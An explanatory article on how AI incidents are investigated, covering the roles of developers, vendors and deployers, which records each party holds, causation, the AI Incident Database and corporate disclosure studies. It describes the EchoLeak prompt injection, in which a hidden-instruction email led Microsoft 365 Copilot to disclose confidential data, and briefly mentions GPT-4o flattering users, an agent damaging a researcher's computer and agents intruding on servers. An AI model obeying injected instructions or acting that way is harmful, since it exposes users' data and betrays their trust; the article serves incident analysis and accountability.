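# Who can find out what happened when an AI system causes harm: the unequal access of developers, deployers and outside reporters

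## What does an investigation of an AI harm have to establish?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system is known or suspected to have contributed to actual harm. Examples include a car crash, a leaked file, a false accusation of fraud, or a wrong medical answer that somebody acts on. Investigating an incident means working out what the system did and how the harm happened, usually to hold somebody responsible or prevent it from happening again. Investigators can rarely get all the facts from one place, because one company trains the model, other companies adapt and deploy it, and the people who notice the harm often belong to none of them.

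*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares differing definitions of an AI "incident". The definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's AI Act require that harm has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, also includes near misses, in which people or property narrowly escaped harm. The choice of definition affects which events anyone has to report. Once somebody has been hurt, the investigator's questions are much the same under any of these definitions.

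### The parties and the system

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chatbot that renews prescriptions and answers questions about them. A software vendor built the chatbot on a language model that another company had trained, and connected it to a database of dosages. When a customer asks how much of his medicine to take, the chatbot gives the wrong dose. He takes it and falls ill, and his daughter reports the incident.

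The company that trained the model is the developer. The vendor is an integrator, a company that makes a product by adapting a model or connecting it to other software. The pharmacy chain, which offers the product to its customers, is the deployer, and the customer is the user. His daughter is an outside reporter, meaning anyone outside the companies that built or ran the system who reports an incident. Journalists, researchers and the victim can also be outside reporters. The investigator is anyone who tries to find out what happened, such as a regulator, a court, the vendor's engineers or the daughter. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

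The AI Act divides the roles differently. Under *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, a "provider" is whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. This covers both the developer and the vendor, though the Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a company that, like the vendor, builds a model into a system. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal and non-professional activity, so the customer is not a deployer. The pharmacy chain is, but if it commissioned the assistant and runs it under its own brand, it may be a provider as well. These labels determine legal duties, but a chain that becomes a provider by putting its logo on the assistant learns nothing more about the model.

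An investigator also has to distinguish the model from the system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model, for today's neural networks, as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. It defines a system as one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the model does not include the system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places before the user's own words) or a database that the system consults while it runs. It does include a small set of extra trained parameters that a vendor can attach to adapt it. Similarly, under a recital of the AI Act (*AI Act Documents*), a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

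Sun and colleagues leave open whether the data that a system retrieves is part of the system or part of its surroundings. The pharmacy's dosage database is data of this kind, and an investigator would have to examine it either way.

In September 2025, a Shanghai court considered the difference between a model and the system built around it. The two makers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app that used another company's model, were accused of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the ability to generate sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court examined how the two had changed the system prompts, configured the safety constraints and designed the interaction, and it convicted them. Testing the model alone could well have confirmed that it was capable of producing such text, but would not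 have shown why the app did so routinely.

### Four things to find out

In the pharmacy case, the investigator has to establish what happened, which system and version did it, why, and whether the customer would have been harmed without it. Each of these was difficult to establish in a real hospital case.

A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that his blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he obtained online, and had used it for three months.

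The doctors had no log of the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not check exactly what it told him. He had read there that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought was likely meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been a reasonable response to what he typed. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested he swap one salt for the other and that he tried it. ChatGPT may have suggested the swap, but nobody has established that it did.

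As a substitute for the log, the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, and its answers included bromide. The reply included a note that context matters but no specific health warning. This is decent evidence that the version they tested could produce such an answer, but weak evidence about the patient's own conversation, because responses vary and depend on what the user has typed before.

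Even with good records, it can be hard to establish when an incident began and ended. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's template for incident reports asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection without formally defining them. The end date could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no definite beginning because it is unclear when the faulty components entered the process.

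An investigation also has to establish which version of the system was involved. Eichenberger and colleagues inferred from the dates that the man had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they couldn't tell which, so they may have tested the wrong model. The model's version is not enough, because a company can change a system's behaviour without changing the model. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites that episode and recommends that every incident report give the exact version of both the model and the system. Without this information, investigators can't group incidents that involve the same system or rerun the system as it was.

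The question of why is wider than it first looks. Ezell and colleagues write about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a database, and they treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Some of these are "system factors", choices in training and design that make a failure more likely. Others are "contextual factors", the circumstances of the particular use. Closest to the harm are "cognitive errors", observable failures in how the agent picked up, interpreted or acted on its inputs. (The label is an analytic convenience, and they disclaim any assumption that agents think like humans.)

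Applied to the pharmacy, the scheme yields competing explanations. The vendor's system prompt may have lacked an instruction to refer dosage questions to a pharmacist. The database may have returned an outdated entry. Or the entry was correct, and the model misread it. More than one of these can be true at once, and they call for different repairs by different companies.

Public information may not be enough to choose between such explanations. Ezell and colleagues tried their scheme on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. It let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. They could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's defences had not filtered out the email, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and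 complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the activity log (the stored record of inputs, outputs and actions), the model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working out an answer) and the change records for Copilot's defences.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

The remaining question is what would have happened if the customer had never opened the assistant. Even a perfect log of the pharmacy conversation would contain only his question, the database entry and the assistant's answer. Philosophers call a claim about what would have happened a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, empiricists' old unease with counterfactuals arose chiefly because such claims refer to "unactualised possibilities".

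Harm has the same structure. According to *Counterfactual harm* (2022), the most widely accepted definition is that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The size of the harm is the difference between how well off she is and how well off she would have been. Measuring that difference requires a baseline, and the right one is not always a world in which the agent does nothing. For a medicine, the natural comparison may be a placebo, while for a negligent medical decision it is standard clinical practice.

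The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether the assistant caused the harm. Suppose the dosage database was wrong, and the pharmacy's staff look up doses in the same database. Without the assistant, the customer would have telephoned the shop and heard the same wrong dose, so by that comparison the assistant made no difference to him. But if the baseline is an assistant with a correct database, the assistant he used made him ill.

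This is also a case of what philosophers call preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would have produced in its absence. Under a simple counterfactual test, the assistant did not cause the harm, because the harm would have happened anyway, even though the customer acted only on the assistant's answer. Courts meet the same problem when they apply the "but for" test, which is whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's conduct. David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known attempt to define causation through counterfactuals, and he later revised it fairly radically in response to doubts about preemption.

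Still, part of the question can be tested. If the vendor can restore the version that was running, with the same inputs and settings, it can correct the database entry and see whether the assistant now gives the right dose. This may take several runs, since the output can vary. But rerunning the system can't show what the customer would have done without the wrong answer. The bromide patient had studied nutrition at college and had decided, as a personal experiment, to eliminate chloride from his diet. He might have come across bromide without a chatbot, or he might have given up because he couldn't find a substitute. His doctors described the case as "influenced by" AI, and their evidence supports little more than that.

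An investigator can therefore hope for a well-supported judgement here, but seldom for proof. The OECD's reporting framework partly allows for this. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, the framework distinguishes systems that were a direct cause from those that were a contributing factor, and it has separate categories for human error and overreliance on the system.

### Facts out of reach and facts that are gone

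As editors of the AI Incident Database, Paeth and colleagues had to classify more than 750 incidents, mostly from news reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures. They call a fact unavailable when somebody holds it but the investigator cannot get it, and unattainable when nobody can recover it because no one recorded it, the record has perished or it was never knowable. They say the counterfactual about the harm can be unattainable.

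Paeth and colleagues grant that developers and deployers have privileged access to technical details and operating conditions, but say their knowledge may still be incomplete or even insufficient. They argue that users and downstream companies may customise a system or integrate it with others, so that key technical facts about it are no longer fixed. Logs may also record too little of the system's inputs and outputs, and somebody may maliciously destroy or corrupt them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave some information missing.

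The editors work with outsiders' reports, so their experience is good evidence of what outsiders lack. They also describe plausible ways in which companies' own knowledge can fail, but they cite no incident in which a company searched everything it had and still could not establish what happened, and they do not estimate how often this occurs. Their advice to investigate anyway and mark the uncertainty does not depend on that frequency. One of the database's classification schemes marks uncertainty by labeling each technical finding "known" or "potential".

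It is easy to confuse a record that is unavailable to investigators with one that is unattainable. Eichenberger and colleagues wrote that they did not have access to the patient's conversation log and, in the same sentence, that they would never be able to know with certainty what he had read. The reason they gave, that each response is unique and builds on earlier inputs, shows only that asking the chatbot again cannot recreate the log. The original may have been in the man's own account or on OpenAI's servers, and the doctors mention no attempt to obtain it from either.

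What the pharmacy customer's daughter can usefully pursue depends on whether the vendor stored her father's conversation, and she may not be able to tell. If the vendor has it and refuses to hand it over, a regulator or a court may be able to compel its release. No later order can help if the conversation was never stored. Only a duty to keep records, already in force when her father typed his question, could have helped.

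## What does each party know, and what can it not see?

The records an investigator needs depend on the explanation she wants to test. If she suspects an outdated entry in the pharmacy's dosage database, the model's training history won't help her. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and match each kind to the records that could confirm it or rule it out. They based the scheme on methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators can use an established classification to trace a crash from the unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation's decisions.

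### Three kinds of cause

System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They can come from the training data and human feedback, the methods that adjust the model's parameters, the system prompt, or the scaffolding (the code that passes text to and from the model and connects it to tools). In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and the company suspected that its training changes were the cause. Because every user of a version gets the same model, one system factor can produce many incidents of the same kind.

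Contextual factors concern the task, the tools or the information available. A request may be ambiguous, or a web page may contain false statements. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that looks up a customer's past orders before it offers advice. The order system limits how many requests it accepts in a given period, and when it rejects one, the agent gives generic advice instead, even though the agent itself has not changed.

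Cognitive errors are visible failures at one of four steps: observation, understanding, decision-making and action. For example, a coding assistant adding payments to a website may fail to observe existing code that does part of the job, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly. It may make a poor decision, such as building its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one exists. It may also carry out a sound plan badly by leaving out the code that handles errors.

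The pharmacy's assistant could have failed at any of these steps even if the database entry was correct. It could have skipped the relevant line or misread a weekly dose as a daily one. It could also have concluded in its reasoning that the question was one for a pharmacist, then answered anyway.

Finding such an error rarely ends the investigation, because cognitive errors have causes of their own. A model may misread an entry because of its training or because the entry is badly laid out. Ezell and colleagues also accept that the categories overlap, so the same factor may fit two of them. They advise choosing whichever category helps to find a repair. This is sensible for a single case, but two investigators could classify the same incident differently, which would make it harder for a regulator to count causes across many reports.

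### Which records test which cause

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into three groups. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. System documentation and access comprises descriptions of how the developer built and trained the system, logs of later changes, the scaffolding code, and the ability to run the system. Tool information covers which tools the agent had, in which versions, what they allowed it to do, and what state they were in, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after a purchase. In condensed form, their matching of records to causes is:

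| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Yes | No | No |
| User's input and outside information, such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Reasoning traces, responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times, identifiers and other log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and scaffolding code | Yes | No | No |
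| Exact settings, and access to the model and system | Yes, mainly for reruns | Yes, mainly for reruns | Yes, mainly for reruns |
| Tool information | No | Yes | No |

Some of these entries look too strict. The user's input counts only as evidence of contextual factors, but nobody can recognise a misreading without seeing the text the model misread. Reasoning traces may be less useful than their three "yes" entries suggest. Ezell and colleagues themselves warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

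In the pharmacy case, two records would distinguish between two of the most likely explanations. If the log shows that the database returned the wrong dose and the assistant repeated it, the fault lies in the data or in the software that picked the entry. If the database returned the right dose but the assistant gave the wrong one, the model made an error. A third possibility is that the system prompt lacked an instruction that would have prevented the wrong answer. To test this, the investigator has to add the instruction and rerun the system under the original settings, including the "temperature", which controls how much the output varies.

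The framework is still a proposal. Ezell and colleagues work through only one case at length, using public information, so they haven't shown that the full set of records would be enough to determine the cause of a real incident.

### Who holds the records

In the pharmacy case, the vendor's software runs the chatbot and sends each question to a model on the developer's servers. The records would then normally be spread as follows:

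| Record | Developer | Integrator (vendor) | Deployer (pharmacy) | User or victim | Outside reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training records | Yes | Only for its own adaptations | No | No | Only what the developer publishes |
| Change logs | For the model | For the product | For its own data and settings | No | Public release notes |
| System prompt | While it keeps the requests | Yes | If it wrote or approved the prompt | No | Only if someone publishes it |
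| Scaffolding logs | No | Yes, if it records them | If the contract gives access | No | No |
| Reasoning traces | While it keeps them | If the developer supplies them | Rarely | Sometimes a summary | No |
| User's input | While it keeps the requests | Yes, if it records them | If the vendor shares them | A copy or a memory | What the user hands over |
| Retrieved documents | Only passages sent to the model | Passages retrieved, if it records them | The full database | Only what the answer repeats | No |
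| Tool state | Only what tools return to the model | For tools it runs | For its own systems | Own accounts and settings | No |
| Real-world outcome | Only if told | Only if told | Partly, through complaints | Yes | Often |

The entries in this table are inferences from how such products usually work, and a contract can change many of them. No party can see everything. The developer is the only party that can examine the original training, but from the database it sees only the passage that the vendor's software attached to the question. If the software picked the entry for the wrong medicine, the developer's records might show that the model accurately repeated what it was given. The vendor can see which entry its software picked, and the pharmacy can check that entry against the rest of the database.

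The pharmacy also knows things that may not be logged, such as whether a pharmacist reviewed the assistant's answers and what staff tell customers who phone instead. Only the customer knows how many tablets he took and whether he sought advice elsewhere. His doctors know what the dose did to him. Without these facts, the companies can't tell whether the wrong answer hurt anyone, even if they can fully explain why the assistant gave it.

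Users can hold technical evidence too. Ezell and colleagues mention the accounts and permissions that a user has given an agent, the user's browser settings and the software on the user's computer. When an agent operates a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data-collection terms in an earlier session.

According to Ezell and colleagues, a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID so the company can find the matching log. Without an ID, the company may have the log but no reason to look at it.

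The records a developer holds also depend on where its model runs and what its customer has agreed to. OpenAI publishes its rules for companies that use an API to connect their software to models on its servers. By default, it keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs through "zero data retention", with some exceptions. If the model uses another company's tool, that company's policy governs the data it receives. A month after the customer fell ill, OpenAI could have deleted its copy of the conversation while a tool provider still had part of it.

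A vendor can also rent a model from a cloud company, in which case the developer may never see the conversation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers deliver their models to AWS, which runs copies in accounts that the developers cannot enter. The developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the models' responses.

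AWS may hold that evidence instead, depending on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives the rules as they stood in November 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt until the end of the year. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags. For some other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

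A classifier that looks for misuse would be unlikely to flag a polite answer that gives the wrong dose. If the vendor had used an OpenAI model through Bedrock and kept no log, the only surviving copy of the conversation might be on the customer's phone. OpenAI would never have had a copy, though the customer's daughter could spend months demanding one from the company.

### What people notice and monitors miss

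Companies watch their systems for signs of trouble. Sidhu and colleagues describe classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower ones that recheck suspicious exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But they conclude that no single party can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread over cloud providers, partner companies and the applications that use a model's output. Some harms, especially diffuse ones, are discovered only when the people affected report them.

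*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often people notice a problem before automated monitoring detects it. The study analysed Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024, which cover services such as Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft's customers use GPT models. It counted an incident as related to generative AI if the incident was linked to such a service or had a word like "GPT" in its title, and it excluded incidents that were still active. This produced hundreds of thousands of incidents, which were compared with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

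People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, and automated monitors reported the rest. For the other services, people reported only 13.7%. One reason is that the AI services were new. About 46% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service.

Another reason is that a monitor may count failed calls but not wrong answers. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It misses a fluent wrong answer because the call that returned it succeeded. Software can look for bad answers by having the model judge its own output, training a second model on human-labelled examples, or comparing several answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues consider none of these methods cheap or fully effective, and they note that users often report the bad answers.

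Among the generative AI incidents, 6.6% of human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. But people were worse at identifying the source of a problem. Engineers had to pass 14.3% of human-reported incidents to a different team, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected, partly because a monitor's report typically includes the name of the failing service. A customer who receives gibberish can't tell whether the cause is a worn-out processor, a wrong setting or a bug. Chen and colleagues found that even the engineers had difficulty finding the cause of unexpected outputs.

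The 38.3% includes reports from both customers and Microsoft's own engineers, and it counts any fault in a service as an "incident", whether or not it hurt anyone, so it is not the share of harms that victims report. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, only 14.5% mainly involved bad output or faulty content filters. The rest were slow or failing services and failed deployments. Severe incidents typically affected many customers, so one man's wrong dose might not have been included in this set.

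The data also come from a single company and stop in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since. The database would omit any harm that nobody reported and no monitor detected. The gap between the AI services and the others is better evidence than the figure, because the same company recorded both over the same years. The gap suggests that a company relying on its monitors would miss more problems with generative AI than with its other services, at least while the AI services are new.

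### What the EchoLeak advisories leave open

EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Researchers reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it. The difficulty here differs from the one in the pharmacy case because one company held most of the evidence and the public saw very little of it.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a catalogue that Spain's national cybersecurity institute maintains, gives the official description of the flaw in one sentence: an unauthorised attacker could inject commands to make Copilot disclose information over a network. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and gives the type as "command injection". GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in another vulnerability database, uses the broader category "injection" in details that Microsoft updated in February 2026. Neither label distinguishes between a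 filter that failed and a model that followed an instruction it should have ignored.

The later record also marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, meaning it runs only on the provider's servers. Outside researchers can often compare the faulty and repaired versions of software that customers install on their own machines, but they have no old copy of Copilot to examine.

Ezell and colleagues could still draw some conclusions from the public advisories. On system factors, they inferred that Copilot's scaffolding had let the malicious email in and failed to stop the confidential data from leaving. This is a safe inference, because the attack could not have worked otherwise. But the design of the defences is not public, so a reader can't tell whether Microsoft had a filter for such emails that missed this one or had no suitable filter. Documentation of the defences and logs from each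 scaffolding component would show which.

It is also clear that the main contextual factor was the hidden instructions being in a mailbox that Copilot could read. But it is unclear how many other emails would have had the same effect. To find out, an investigator would need the email and the intermediate prompts that Copilot's software built from it, and would then have to test variations of the email on the unrepaired version of Copilot.

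The advisories are least informative about cognitive errors because they don't show whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own request (an error of understanding) or identified them as malicious and complied anyway (an error of decision-making). A developer might address the first error by training the model to distinguish the sources of the text it reads, but that training would not address the second.

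Ezell and colleagues would also want the change log for the repair, to judge whether it was adequate. Microsoft could have blocked the kind of email that the researchers sent, or it could have made the model less likely to follow hidden commands in general. Either repair would stop the original demonstration from working, so an outsider who repeated it would learn little about the remaining risk.

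Even the claim that EchoLeak harmed nobody depends on Microsoft's word. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that no attacker had exploited the flaw and that users did not need to do anything. This may well be true, but the evidence would be in Microsoft's activity logs and its customers' mailboxes. Outside researchers could read neither, and customers had little reason to check after being told they did not need to act.

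## How much can outside reporters establish on their own?

The pharmacy customer's daughter has her father's memory of the conversation, perhaps a screenshot of the answer, the packaging of the medicine and her own access to the chatbot. Outside reporters usually work from material like this, along with news stories, court papers and whatever the companies publish. These sources often show that somebody was hurt and that a particular product was involved, but rarely why the product failed.

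Outsiders can establish much more when the system acted on their own machines. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave an agent access to his computer and it made changes that left the machine unusable. He had written the agent's scaffolding, so he had a record of the commands it ran. A company can also trace an intruder through its own servers, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents broke in. But the pharmacy's chatbot runs on other people's servers, and a screenshot of it doesn't show the system prompt or the database entry. Court papers may contain more, including chat records that a company had to hand over, but a complaint gives only one side's allegations.

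The public record is most detailed when an official body has investigated and published its findings. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) cites a study of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. The study used public reports to identify 24 sources of risk, ranging from the technology to the company's culture. Richards and colleagues consider the case unusual because regulators had uncovered many of the details. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation.

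### How the database is compiled

Anyone can submit a published source to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors decide what to do with it. Their manual, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), distinguishes a report, which is a single source document, from an incident, which is the event that one or more reports describe. Editors therefore add a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing incident. They write a neutral summary of about 500 characters and name the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. They use words such as "reportedly" where the sources leave doubt, and do not rule on whether each claim is true.

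Editors decide whether an event belongs in the database by applying a loose version of the courts' "but for" test to the published sources. An entry therefore shows that an AI system plausibly played an important part, but not that the system had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

The father's case would qualify, but only after a newspaper, a court or the daughter had published an account of it. If a thousand other customers were told the same wrong dose and ignored it, Atherton and McGregor would normally treat those answers as product errors, because nobody relied on them. The database therefore cannot show how often a system fails.

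### What "known" and "potential" mean

News reports seldom contain enough technical detail to identify a cause. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, propose a way to infer likely causes. An annotator finds the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, in the reports. She then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal and uses expert knowledge of such systems to infer which methods this one probably used. From the goal and the methods, she infers which technical failures probably occurred. She marks each label "known" or "potential" and attaches the supporting text, along with her reasoning if it needs explaining.

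The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the incident, and a "potential" failure as one that "probably" did. Both labels describe the annotator's confidence, so an annotator can label a failure "known" even if the company hasn't confirmed it and nobody has found it by examining the system.

Incident 72, Pittaras and McGregor's example, shows how much inference this can involve. In October 2017, a Palestinian man posted a photograph of himself in front of a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with the caption "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software mistranslated the caption as a threat. According to Euronews' *Erroneous translation of Palestinian man's Facebook post gets him arrested* (2017), the Israeli police knew that attackers had used bulldozers before, so they arrested him. They released him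 a few hours later, after questioning him and realising their mistake.

The AI Incident Database has 26 reports of this incident, but the accounts differ even on what the software's output was. Euronews gives both "attack them" and "hurt them" as English translations. The summary on the database's *Palestinian Facebook users* page gives "hurt them" as the Hebrew translation. Another report gives "attack them" as the Hebrew and "hurt them" as the English.

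The system's goal was clearly translation. One report mentions that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks for translation, which supports a label for the method. The cause of the failure is harder to establish. A report in the database notes that Arabic has many dialects and is particularly difficult for translation software. The example's failure labels are "limited training data" and "distributional bias", which here would mean that the training text represented some kinds of Arabic poorly.

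These are reasonable guesses about translation software of that period. But the reports do not show what text Facebook used to train its software or how the software processed this caption. A bug in the code that prepared the text could have produced the same error. Facebook could have tested these explanations by running the caption through the version it was using at the time. The scheme also covers only technical failures, so it has no label for the decision to arrest a man based on a machine translation.

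In the first 41 incidents Pittaras and McGregor report on, 49% of the labels were "known" and 51% "potential". Annotators listed an average of 3.8 technical failures per incident but only 1.2 goals. Some incidents have several causes, but annotators may also have listed several failures because they could not rule any out.

The database's most common "potential" failures include a limited dataset and underfitting (the model learned too little from its training data). An outsider cannot check either without the training records. Several of the most common "known" failures, such as generating misinformation, are closer to describing what the system did. Investigators can use the labels to find similar cases and decide what to test, but counting the labels would not show how often each cause occurs.

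### How little companies add to the public record

Since 2023, the database's editors have also tagged official responses from developers and deployers, hoping to obtain details that news reports lack. To examine the results, Richards and colleagues downloaded the database in March 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified every incident by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents with a tagged response.

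The editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer. (One passage in the study gives the total as 64, but the other figures fit 163.) The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a company's report on a security robot that collided with a toddler. According to Richards and colleagues, none of the five had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from, and no company appeared to have submitted its own response to the database.

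Many of the other tagged reports recorded the reactions of victims, lawmakers and other people who had not built or run the system. Some quoted a company's answer to a journalist, in which the company often blamed somebody else. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. That may have been relevant, but readers could not tell from the statement whether the hospital had changed anything.

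The study covers only what reached the database, which consists almost entirely of English-language media reports. It would miss an explanation that a company posted on its own website if nobody submitted the page. Companies sometimes publish such explanations. A few weeks after the researchers downloaded their data, OpenAI published one for the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. The finding is therefore good evidence that the request for responses failed, but weaker evidence of how often companies explain incidents anywhere.

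Companies listed on US stock exchanges also have to file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can be liable for misstatements in them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked whether incidents in the database later appeared in these filings. They fixed their main method in advance. They started with 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

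Only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, were identifiable in the filings. One was the failure of Zillow's algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, which the company said had cost it about $304 million to wind down. For three more incidents, the filings described a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly identifying the event. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained no related language. Only 84 of the 278 incidents had a filing that mentioned both the technology and the harm.

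This does not show that the companies broke the law or hid anything. Securities law requires companies to tell investors what is financially important, and a single wrong answer from a chatbot seldom is. Chincholikar and Chawla also left out earnings calls and company websites, and excluded 243 incidents because the companies were private. Four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of the 307 incidents. But when the researchers excluded the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the rest still had neither kind of specific disclosure.

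A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), examined whether companies had warned of the kind of harm that occurred. It combined three incident databases and found 1,901 incidents for which the company had filings both before and after the event. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Language models did most of the classification, but they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 filing passages.

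The two studies share some data, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Even a relevant warning is of little help to an investigator. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed that type of risk, but the student could not have learned from the disclosure why Gemini wrote the message.

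### Asking the chatbot again

Since the companies publish so little, the daughter might try to recreate her father's conversation. Suppose she types his question into 300 new conversations with the chatbot and gets the right dose every time. Her results would suggest that her father misremembered, but less strongly than they appear to.

Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong dose in a fraction *p* of such conversations. If the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

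(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tries, the bound is about 1%. A chatbot that gave the wrong dose 1% of the time would still pass the daughter's test about once in 20 attempts. At that rate, it would give about 10,000 wrong doses if customers asked the question a million times. The true rate could also be zero, because clean results only limit how high it is likely to be.

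A person typing by hand can't realistically find rare failures. The daughter would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Such failures still matter because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, popular language models have millions of users, so even a small error rate can affect thousands of people.

The same calculation applies to any search that finds nothing. To check whether their keyword searches had missed any specific disclosures, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the 300 incidents without one. They found no misses and correctly calculated an upper bound of about 7.2% on the miss rate. But they had taken 20 of the 40 from the 278 incidents with general language and 20 from the 22 without it. For the larger group alone, 20 results with no misses give an upper bound of about 14%, so the searches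 could have missed specific disclosures for up to 39 incidents. Even then, about 85% of the 307 incidents would have no specific disclosure, so the main finding would still hold.

The bound also holds only if every try repeats the original conditions, and the daughter can't be sure of that. Any of the companies may have changed its part of the system since her father asked his question. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so anyone who tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT a week later was using a different version with the same name.

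The chatbot may also have had information about her father that it doesn't have about her. He could have mentioned another medicine earlier in the conversation, or been logged in to an account that listed his prescriptions. Some chatbots have a memory feature that adds notes from a user's past conversations to the context. If the error depended on any of this, the daughter would learn almost nothing about it from 30,000 clean tries on her own account.

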